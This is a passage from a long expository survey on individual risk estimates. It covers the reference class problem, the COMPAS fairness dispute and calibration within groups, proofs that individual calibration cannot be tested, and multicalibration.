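| Women with diabetes | 5,000 | 400 | 8% |
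| Athletes | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Athletes with diabetes | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |

All four rates are counted correctly, and she belongs to all four groups. The rates for diabetics and athletes don't determine the rate for women who are both. The other rows alone would be consistent with all 12 of those women having heart attacks, or with none. Devanesan makes a similar point about a patient who takes two drugs. The effect of each drug may be known, but when the drugs are taken together their effects could add up or cancel out, or the combination could do harm.

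Even if the number is a degree of belief, a doctor still has to decide how much her belief should depend on the 8% and how much on the 1%. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions has this problem. A theory that allows any consistent beliefs avoids it but offers no guidance. If a theory requires beliefs to fit the evidence, it has to specify which evidence counts and how.

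Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is how a person can have a single true probability when the probability differs between the classes they belong to. He thinks this problem disappears if we treat all probabilities as conditional. On this view, John Smith has no unconditional probability of living to 61, only a probability of doing so given that he is, for example, "a consumptive Englishman aged 50". The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

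### Using the narrowest class with reliable data

The standard advice is to use the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. The best formal argument for it is in Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Thorn considers a forecaster who can sort people into certain groups but can't tell the members of a group apart, and so must give them all the same probability. Thorn proves that the forecaster gets the best total accuracy, on any proper measure including the Brier score, by using the actual frequency in each of the finest groups.

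The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the frequencies. In practice they are estimates, and estimates from small groups can be far off. Suppose the true rate among athletes with diabetes is 5%. Using the 8% for all women with diabetes gives a squared error of 0.03², or 0.0009. Using the observed rate among n athletes with diabetes gives an expected squared error of

0.05 × 0.95 / n = 0.0475 / n,

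which is below 0.0009 only if n is at least 53. With 12 women, the broader class gives the better estimate.

If the true rate were 1%, however, the narrower class would be better even with only three women. The number of people needed therefore depends on how much the narrow class differs from the broad one, which a small sample can't show. Thorn proposes using what is known about the broad class to infer a likely rate for the narrow one. This is sensible, but the result depends on assumptions about how subgroups vary. The rule also can't be used to choose between diabetics and athletes when there are no data on people who are both, since neither class is a subset of the other.

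Taken to its limit, the rule leads to a class that contains only the patient. The frequency in that class is either 0 or 1, and nobody will know which until the ten years are over. Thorn sets such classes aside because there is no useful information about their frequencies. In practice, how narrow the class can be depends on what researchers measured and how many people they recruited. A larger study could therefore change her estimate from 8% to 5% without any change in her heart.

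Dawid sees no clear reason to expect the rates to settle down as researchers add more detail, and little evidence that they do. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since the more detail a study includes, the fewer people match the patient. If the rates did settle, they would approach what Dawid calls the "deep" risk, which would take into account everything there is to know about a person.

### If the future is already fixed

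With enough detail, the rates might settle only at 0 or 1. Someone who knew the position and motion of every molecule in a coin, a thumb and a table might be able to predict every toss. If the same is true of heart attacks, the only correct values are 0 and 1, and the 58-year-old man's estimate of 12% is wrong however well calibrated the model is. An estimate could then be correct for each individual only if prediction were perfect.

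Dawid is inclined to see this as a misunderstanding, because nobody who asks about the risk of heads wants an answer based on molecules. But he admits that it is hard to say which details are appropriate and which are too fine.

Real chance in nature would not make individual risks much easier to find either. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that physicists disagree about whether quantum mechanics involves real chance. Even if it does, nobody could measure the complete quantum state of a coin toss or calculate what follows from it. A patient's true chance of a heart attack would be at least as inaccessible.

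### From individual forecasts to group frequencies

Because none of the attempts to get from groups to individuals fully succeeds, Dawid also tries going from individuals to groups. He starts with a forecaster who gives each person a probability based only on specified information, then checks the forecasts against what happens. This does not require assuming that true individual risks exist.

The weakest check requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency. A stricter one, the ordinary calibration described earlier, requires events with a forecast of 30% to happen 30% of the time. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes both checks but fails if we look only at the odd-numbered days. The strictest check requires forecasts to match the frequency in every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays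 that follow two days of rain.

Forecasters can't reasonably object to these checks, because their own probabilities imply that they are certain to pass in the long run. Failure therefore discredits the forecasts.

The strictest check almost completely determines the forecasts. Suppose two parole forecasters have the same information and both pass, but the first one's estimates are at least five percentage points higher for infinitely many prisoners. Anyone with that information could pick out those prisoners as a group. The group's reoffending rate would have to match each forecaster's average estimate, which is impossible when the two averages are at least five points apart. Their forecasts must therefore become practically identical in the long run.

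The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, sorts offenders into nine categories. If the category is the only information available, the only forecasts that pass are the actual reoffending rates in those categories, so an individual's risk is the rate in his category.

This is the closest Dawid comes to deriving individual risks from observable facts, and he lists several limits. The forecasts have to agree only in an infinite sequence, so changing the numbers for the first million prisoners would not affect whether the forecaster passes. No forecasting method is guaranteed to pass whatever happens. The result can also depend on which people are in the sequence and their order.

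Even without these problems, the risks would depend on the information used. Forecasts based on more detailed information would be different and could also pass, just as ADNEX's scores with and without the blood test can both be calibrated. Intermediate probabilities therefore make sense even if the future is fixed. A forecaster who lacks the details that settle the outcome can correctly say 40%, although one who had them would say 0% or 100%.

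### Do individual risks exist?

In *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, Dekkers and Mulder (2020) argue on pragmatic, epistemic, conceptual and ontological grounds that medicine will never predict perfectly who gets a disease. They write that the hope for such prediction depends on the assumption that individual risks "in the relevant sense exist".

Cancer in paired organs provides some of the best evidence that chance helps determine who gets the disease. When a woman develops cancer in one breast, the other has the same inherited genes and has had almost the same exposures. If those factors determined who gets cancer, the second breast would be at high risk. But according to *Post–Modern Epidemiology*, its risk is only slightly higher than in the general population. Such cases suggest that even complete genetic and exposure records would leave most individual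 outcomes uncertain. They don't prove that chance is real, because the two breasts may differ in unmeasured ways, and treatment for the first cancer may protect the other breast.

In *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, an editorial on their paper, Ahlbom (2020) finds the argument convincing and takes it as a reminder that the field studies populations rather than individual patients. But giving up on perfect prediction doesn't settle what a doctor should say to the man with a score of 12%, who still has to decide whether to take a statin.

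Dawid also denies that objective individual risks exist ("there are no such things!"), but he would keep the term. He imagines having to assess Cain, a prisoner who might be violent if paroled. Dawid would consider everything he knew about Cain and about other people, and state the odds at which he would bet on a violent act. A parole board would have no reason to care about one statistician's betting odds alone. But if his earlier forecasts had matched outcomes in a suitable range of groups, the board could have limited confidence in this one, and could expect other well-tested forecasters to give similar numbers.

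Using more of what is known about Cain could make the forecast more informative, but also harder to validate. Dawid thinks courts might reasonably prefer a short list of characteristics, which could be set by law. A prisoner could then appeal if the list left out something important about his case.

Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is a problem. On his account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which simplifies a situation and then converts the simplified description into a number. Jolie's doctors described her as a carrier of a mutation and looked up the rate for carriers. Standard roulette odds similarly take into account only the symmetry of the wheel. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that also used other measurements and predicted roulette better than the standard odds. If every probability depends on a method, there is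 no number independent of a method that a doctor could fail to find. Höltgen therefore thinks that Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, provided she understood that the number depended on a model.

He asks where the forecasts need to be calibrated for practical purposes, rather than which class is the true one. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, it makes sense to take one whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this rule gives the best total result of any rule based on a fixed threshold, though other choices may do better. Over ten days there are 1,024 ways to decide when to take the umbrella, and comparing all of them correctly would require a forecast of 0 or 1 every day.

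Past calibration is also evidence of future calibration, if the new cases resemble the old ones. Höltgen calculates that if a method's forecasts are 20 percentage points too high on average in a whole population, the average error would be smaller than five points in at most about 0.4% of possible samples of 500 cases.

Höltgen's argument works well against the metaphysical problem, which Hájek had already dissolved in a similar way. It helps the athlete with diabetes less, because the 8% and the 1% can both come from methods that are calibrated on their own groups, and she has to make a single decision about her heart. Höltgen advises choosing the method that can be expected to be calibrated on the cases of interest, but the cases most like hers are the 12 women, and there is hardly any data about them.

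Höltgen also acknowledges that someone who makes only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't assume that the forecasts will be calibrated on so small a set. A good forecasting record still gives the patient some reason to rely on the number, but he suggests that she may want to be more cautious than someone who makes many small bets.

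## Whether scores calibrated within groups mean the same for each person

A risk tool can be calibrated for all defendants taken together while its scores are too high for one race and too low for another. Many researchers therefore check calibration separately within groups such as races and sexes. Scores are calibrated within groups if, for every score s and every group g on a chosen list,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group = g) = s.

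If the list consists of races, 30% of the Black defendants with a score of 30% must reoffend, and so must 30% of the white defendants with that score. Tools such as COMPAS give points from 1 to 10 instead of probabilities, so researchers use a weaker version for them, in which each score must correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group, whatever that rate is.

Supporters say that a score calibrated within groups means the same thing whoever receives it. Hedden (2021) writes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a score should have "the same evidential value, regardless of the group to which the individual belongs". Mayson writes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that a high-risk label from COMPAS meant "the same chance of rearrest" for Black and white defendants, although she doesn't treat this as the only measure of equality.

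Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, describes a problem with scores that aren't calibrated within groups. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. Among those detained with a score of 8, detention is needless for 20% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants. Long compares this to using calibrated scores but setting the threshold for detention at 6 for Black defendants and 8 for white defendants. The judge unintentionally treats a needless detention as less serious when the defendant is Black.

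Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for each individual, because everyone belongs to many groups. She is responding to a debate that grew out of a dispute over COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, a team of journalists accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The journalists combined medium and high into one "higher risk" category:

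| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated as low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. Black defendants were therefore more likely to be harmed by a mistake, and white defendants were more likely to benefit from one.

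Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, grouped people by their label instead. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. This share is called the predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that Flores and colleagues also defended COMPAS, arguing that its scores were calibrated by race. In Mayson's view, both sides were right but emphasised different measures of equality.

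### Why equal predictive value can produce unequal error rates

Chouldechova shows that simple arithmetic links the two sides' figures. Let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. Among N people, p × N have the outcome, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people without the outcome, (1 − p) × N, gives

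FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Take a tool with a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct ones) | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
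| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend. But people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, because the first group has more wrong flags and fewer people who do not reoffend.

The tool could keep its predictive value and lower the first group's false positive rate to 17%, but it would then miss 74% of the people in that group who reoffend. Raising the second group's rate to 40% would be impossible at that predictive value, because even if the tool flagged all 300 people who reoffend, it would wrongly flag only 200 of the other 700, or 29%.

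In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's predictive value and false negative rate had equalled their overall values (61% and 37%) in both groups, these base rates would have given false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. However, the base rates are rates of arrest, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could account for some of the difference between them.

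According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data also contained a processing error that raised the share of people with a new arrest within two years from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds. But a lower base rate means a lower predictive value, and by the formula, a higher-risk label would have been right about 52% of the time at the corrected rate instead of 61%.

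### The conflict without a cut-off

Moving the line between low and higher risk would not remove the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider the scores themselves and ask for three things:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that they "mean what they claim to mean".
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
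- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, or equivalently p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

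If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. For example, average scores of 0.3 for x and 0.7 for y are possible only with a base rate of 50%. In a group with a base rate of 30%, if the people who reoffend average 0.7, everyone else must average about 0.13. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1, and the first equation holds for any base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can't all hold, even approximately, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as algorithms. They don't recommend which condition to give up. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates in more cases.

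### Hedden's defence of calibration

Hedden would keep calibration and give up the other criteria. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then assigning the people at random to two rooms. A forecaster uses the number on each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Nothing about this method is unfair to anyone because of their room. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results could be:

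| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Share landing heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, because the risks in room B are all close to 50%, which makes the outcomes harder to predict. The predictive values also differ, so calibration within groups does not guarantee equal predictive value. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of these rates to be equal. Of the eleven criteria he examines, only calibration within groups always holds in this example.

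The rooms example also casts doubt on Long's statement that calibrated scores with a single threshold always produce a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. The false positive rate also depends on how risks are spread within each group. If a tool predicted perfectly in the group with the higher base rate, its false positive rate there would be zero.

Long agrees with Hedden that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, and illustrates this with essay grades. In each of two classes, 80% of the essays a teacher grades B deserve a B. The first class has 20 essays that deserve an A, and the teacher wrongly gives 2 of them a B, a false positive rate of 10%. The second has 10, and the teacher wrongly gives 4 of them a B, a rate of 40%. A student in the second class who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long denies that the teacher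 was unfair to that class. He allows different thresholds for different groups if errors harm one group more. For example, detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, and that would be a reason for a different threshold whatever the base rates were.

The coin example shows only that calibration passes one test. Hedden also argues that, without calibration, a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on a person's group. Not everyone accepts that this would be unfair. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring decisions. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that fairness may require calibration in some cases but not others.

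### Emily's score of 8

Hu objects to the step from a fact about a group to the meaning of one person's score. Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. Calibration within groups is supposed to matter because it tells a judge what a score means for the person who received it.
2. That person belongs to many groups, and the scores may be calibrated in some of them but not in others.
3. Calibration by race therefore settles what the score means for this person only if race is the right reference class for them.
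4. For scores to be comparable between people, race would have to be the right reference class for everyone.
5. Supporters of calibration give no argument for this, and it is very unlikely to be true.

She concludes that calibration by race does not ensure that two people's scores mean the same thing. Her example is a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning 80%, to equal numbers of people in eight groups:

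| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Averaging the four rows for white people gives her a risk of 80%, as does averaging the four rows for 20-year-olds, but averaging the rows for women gives 67.5%. Narrowing the group doesn't move the rate steadily in one direction. It falls from 80% for white people to 65% for white women, then rises to 70% for 20-year-old white women, the row that matches Emily on all three facts.

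The tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. The grouping loss among people who score 8 is 0.0225. Checks by race and age would detect none of it, while a check by sex would detect 0.0156, or about 70% of it.

In the table, learning Emily's sex clearly should change a judge's estimate of her risk, so race is not the right reference class for everyone. Real tools show a similar pattern. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated as high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Women may have had lower scores within the high-risk band, which could explain part of the gap. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Chouldechova cites early evidence that the PCRA, a tool for supervising people convicted in US federal courts, was also calibrated by race but not by gender.

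### Which groups should count?

Hu also makes the stronger claim that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. She points out that for any other predictor, we can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. For example, the people who score 80% and do not reoffend form a group with a reoffending rate of zero, so the score is badly miscalibrated for that group.

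But nobody can identify this group until the outcomes are known. The labels on Hedden's coins would also fail this test, because none of the people whose 75% coins land tails get heads. The labels still give each coin's exact chance, so failing the test does not show that they are wrong.

If instead only groups defined by recorded features count, as in the strictest of Dawid's checks, an imperfect tool can be calibrated within every group. In Hu's example, the tool would score each row at its own rate, so Emily's score would be 70%. Three in ten people with her features would still not have the outcome, but checking groups defined by race, age and sex would reveal no error.

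Strong calibration is unattainable for most real tools. Multicalibration is a more practical goal that requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups. Hu accepts that multicalibration may improve predictions but argues that it cannot ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone.

The claim about perfect predictors is therefore too strong if only recorded features count, but Hu's main argument doesn't depend on it. Her table uses only race, age and sex, which a court would normally know. Even a tool strongly calibrated on these features would give Emily only the rate among people who match her on all three. If the court also recorded drug dependence, the people in Emily's row might divide into some with a risk of 50% and others with a risk of 90%.

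A supporter of calibration could correctly reply that an 8 does mean 80% for everyone when the judge knows only each person's score and race. Hu answers that a lack of information may force the judge to use race as the reference class, but does not make race a good choice. Judges also usually know more about a defendant than a score and race.

She adds that anyone with a general method for finding the right reference class could look up the rate in that class and would not need calibration. This argument is less convincing, because the people who check a tool are often not the people who use it. A developer with detailed records can test calibration in many combinations of features, and a judge without those records can still benefit from the result.

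Failing a calibration check can be more informative than passing one. The scores in the table pass the checks by race and age even though people with the same score have very different risks. They fail the check by sex, which proves that some men and women with a score of 8 have different risks. Hu does not rule out using calibration this way, to find problems.

### Two replies

One reply is that calibration was only meant to describe groups, so a score of 8 means the same for the average woman as for the average man. Hu objects that tools give scores to individuals, and that the average woman is a statistical fiction. It would be "cold comfort" to Emily to learn that members of one of her groups get accurate scores on average. If calibration describes only groups, it also loses its main attraction, which was that a judge could use it to interpret one person's score.

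Group averages still matter to anyone who sets a policy. In Long's example, detaining 1,000 Black defendants with a risk score of 8 would detain 400 people needlessly, compared with 200 among 1,000 white defendants with the same score. Avoiding that difference is a good reason to check calibration by race, even if the check cannot show what the score means for any one defendant. Hu acknowledges that her argument may not trouble people who care about fairness to groups.

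The other reply comes from Hedden's account of fairness, which concerns unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, rather than unfairness to groups or every kind of unfairness to individuals. An interviewer who rejects an applicant for poor eye contact may be unfair, but if eye contact has nothing to do with race, the unfairness is not because of the applicant's race. On this view, a tool that is miscalibrated by race seems to treat people differently because of their race, and calibration would prevent this.

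Hu answers that this still assumes, without argument, that race is the right reference class. She also points out that miscalibration does not show why a particular score is wrong. If a judge relies only on the score of a 35-year-old Black man, the statistics do not show that the judge is treating him as a Black person rather than as a man or a 35-year-old. A tool can do badly for a minority because its training data included too few of its members, but showing that this is the reason requires evidence about how the tool works.

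A variation on the coin example, which Hedden discusses in a footnote, supports Hu's point about causes. The coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. If the rooms are the same size, a forecaster who ignores room membership would give everyone a score of 20%, which is too high in room A and too low in room B. Only a forecaster who uses room membership can be calibrated within both rooms. Hedden would rather allow its use than give up calibration. But the forecaster who ignored it gave everyone the same score, so it is hard to see how the miscalibration could amount to treating people differently because of their room.

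## Whether correctness for each individual can be tested or guaranteed

Using a more detailed record makes an estimate more specific to the individual but harder to check. With a full medical or criminal record, most combinations of features occur only once, so there is only one person's outcome, rather than a frequency, to compare with the estimate.

### Many sets of probabilities fit the same outcomes

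Take four invented prisoners with different records, two of whom reoffend. Here are three sets of individual probabilities that someone might propose for them:

| Prisoner | Reoffends? | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ben | no | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Carla | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| David | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Each set predicts two events, and two occurred. The outcomes don't rule out any of the three sets. Set C fits best, because it makes these outcomes certain, while B gives them a 23% chance and A a 6% chance. But there are 16 possible patterns of outcomes for four people, and whichever occurred, anyone could write down a matching set of 0s and 1s afterwards. C's perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the outcomes were fixed in advance.

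Data on more prisoners would not help, since each prisoner adds one outcome and one unknown probability. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) makes the same point about rain. In one world, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In another, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records would look the same in both worlds. Individual probabilities are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that no amount of data on outcomes can determine them.

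If many people had the same features, researchers could count outcomes for each combination of features. But Höltgen and Williamson (2023) argue in *On the Richness of Calibration* that having so much data for every combination would suggest that the descriptions of people are too coarse to treat them adequately. Researchers could also assume that people with similar features have similar risks. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) write in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that such assumptions are hard to verify and help less as the number of features grows.

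### A proof that no test can work

Zhao and colleagues stated this obstacle formally and proved it as a theorem. They consider numerical outcomes, such as months of survival, rather than yes-or-no outcomes. For each person, the forecaster gives a probability distribution, with a mark for every probability. The 90% mark, for example, is the value that the forecast gives the outcome a 90% chance of falling below.

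A forecaster is individually calibrated if, for every person, the outcome falls below each mark with the stated probability. The error for one person is the average, over all marks r from 0 to 1, of

|P(outcome falls below mark r) − r|.

If the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same features, this error is zero only when the forecast equals the person's true distribution.

The theorem applies when the data are a random sample, no exact combination of features is common enough to recur, and the forecaster does not randomise. If a test based on the data and the forecaster has some probability κ above zero of giving the result "yes, individually calibrated", then there is another possible world in which the forecaster's error is at least 1/4 for practically everyone, yet the probability of a "yes" is still at least κ.

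The proof uses the same idea as the rain example. Suppose the forecasts are exactly right, and imagine drawing one outcome for every possible person from their true distribution and fixing it. Since nobody appears twice in the data, a sample from a fixed world drawn at random this way has the same distribution as a sample from the original one. The forecasts' average chance of passing the test across all the fixed worlds is therefore κ, so in at least one of them the chance is κ or more. But in a fixed world each person's outcome always falls at the same percentile of their forecast, say the 30th, when it should be spread evenly over all percentiles, so the error is at least 1/4.

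It follows that no training method can guarantee individual calibration, because the guarantee would itself serve as a test. The same reasoning applies to outcomes that either happen or don't. If a score of 20% passes a test when everyone's risk is 20%, it is just as likely to pass when a random fifth of the people are certain to have the outcome and the rest are certain not to.

### Adding randomness to the forecast

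The theorem does not cover forecasters who randomise, and Zhao and colleagues use this as a way out. Before each forecast, their forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1, then tries to place the forecast so that the actual outcome will land on mark r. Suppose a patient will live for 24 months and the forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 6 months:

| Random number r | Centre of the forecast | Where 24 months lands |
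|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.7 months | 10% mark |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 50% mark |
| 0.9 | 16.3 months | 90% mark |

Over all possible draws, the outcome falls below the forecast's 10% mark one time in ten, below its 50% mark half the time, and so on, as individual calibration requires. This holds even if the patient's lifespan is already fixed, because the forecast varies instead.

A tester can check such a forecaster with only one outcome per person. The tester knows each r, so they can count how often an outcome lands too far from the intended mark. With 1,000 people, the observed share of misses has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true share by more than about four percentage points.

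But the forecaster has to estimate the 24 months. If the estimate is 30 months and r is 0.5, the outcome lands on the 16% mark instead of the 50% mark. If the standard deviation were 60 months, the same mistake would put the outcome on the 46% mark, which is nearly right. Vague forecasts therefore make individual calibration easy, and a forecaster can even achieve it perfectly while ignoring the person's features.

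Zhao and colleagues therefore also train their models to give narrow forecasts. When they predicted crime rates from neighbourhood characteristics, putting more weight on individual calibration reduced the errors in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts wider. In a simulation of a bank, the randomised forecasts did worse than ordinary ones when customers applied for loans at random. They did better when unqualified customers applied because they knew the bank was overestimating them. Randomising helped in that case because it left fewer predictable mistakes to exploit.

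A patient has less reason to be satisfied, because she has to choose a treatment using whichever forecast she receives, the one centred on 16 months or the one centred on 32. It helps her little that the errors would balance over all the draws the forecaster could have made. Two prisoners with identical records could also receive different forecasts, and one of them could be refused parole because of a random number. Averaging many draws would not solve the problem because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it removes the guarantee.

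### Insurance against a wrong probability

Two of the same researchers, Zhao and Ermon, then proposed protecting people from the consequences of wrong probabilities by having the forecaster accept bets on its own forecasts (*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, 2021).

In one example, Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster says that it has a 50% chance of working for her, so she expects to gain $4, but she worries that the 50% is wrong. She proposes a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't. The bet would guarantee her a $4 gain. The forecaster should accept, because the bet is fair if the chance is 50%.

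If the true chance is 10%, Alice would lose $0.80 on average without the bet. With the bet, she still gains $4, and the forecaster loses $4.80 on average.

The method works for any decision with two possible outcomes. The size of the bet depends only on how much better one outcome is for the person than the other, which they know, so the true probability can remain unknown. The forecaster can also state a margin of error and charge for it. If the forecast were 50% plus or minus 5 points, Alice would pay $0.60 and be certain of $3.40, which is what she would expect to gain if the chance were 45%.

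The forecaster can afford this because it bets with many people and needs only to break even on average. Some customers may know more than the forecaster and bet only when the forecast is wrong. Zhao and Ermon prove that the forecaster can still reduce its average loss to zero in the long run by adjusting its forecasts and margins in response to past wins and losses. In their simulation of an airline that accepted bets on delays, cautious passengers made better decisions, and the airline earned more because more of them bought tickets.

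Insurance gives Alice the financial benefit of a correct probability without making the probability correct. It works well for losses that money can compensate for, such as a missed connection. A needless operation or a year in prison is harder to price, and few people would accept a court that detained a man on a wrong estimate and compensated him afterwards.

### Passing tests without knowing the probabilities

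Passing a test may not show that a forecaster knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, which decides each day whether it rains. If the forecaster does not randomise, Nature can always make the forecasts badly miscalibrated by sending rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and sunshine otherwise. But a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run whatever the weather, without knowing any meteorology.

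Their later survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (2011), gives a short proof. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy in advance, including any random choices it may make. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of values, and be almost perfectly calibrated. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can randomise does as well without seeing the opponent's strategy as with it. So there must be a single randomised forecasting method that is almost perfectly calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

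Stricter calibration tests have the same weakness. Some check the forecasts only on selected days, such as those that follow two days of rain. According to the survey, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can pass every such check that a computer program could carry out. Dawid's warning that no method is guaranteed to pass his strictest check therefore applies only to forecasters who do not randomise.

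Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration. He proved that if a test gives a verdict after a limited number of forecasts and, at least 95% of the time, passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing about the process can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes are. The proof uses the same kind of game. A forecaster who knew Nature's probabilities could repeat them and pass, so by a version of the minimax theorem some randomised method passes at least 95% of the time whatever Nature does. Keeping the choice of test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among tests that pass true experts is itself such a test. Shmaya later removed the limit on the number of forecasts and proved the result for practically every test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes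 observed.

These results rule out a general test that only people who know the true probabilities can pass. They do not imply that ADNEX's performance is an illusion. The ignorant forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast and chooses its forecasts to pass the test, while ADNEX's formula was fixed before the validation patients arrived.

Researchers have found several ways around the theorem by changing its assumptions:

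- Limits on computing power. According to the survey, Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem with no known fast solution on ordinary computers.
- Limits on the process. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate, provided the outcomes come from an exchangeable process and the test can run forever.
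- Contracts. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes. If experts can gather more information after signing, some contracts attract them but not charlatans.
- Comparisons. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test that compares them can identify which one. If neither does, both may pass.

### Multicalibration

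Because no test can establish that every individual score is correct, computer scientists have looked for the strongest requirement that can be checked against data. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection chosen by the developer. The groups can overlap, and the collection might include every group defined by combining four recorded attributes. Very small groups are excluded because they contain too little data.

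The algorithm starts from any model and repeats three steps:

1. Find a group and a score level at which the average score differs from the outcome rate by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Shift those people's scores by the size of the gap.
3. Check all the groups again, and stop when no such gap remains.

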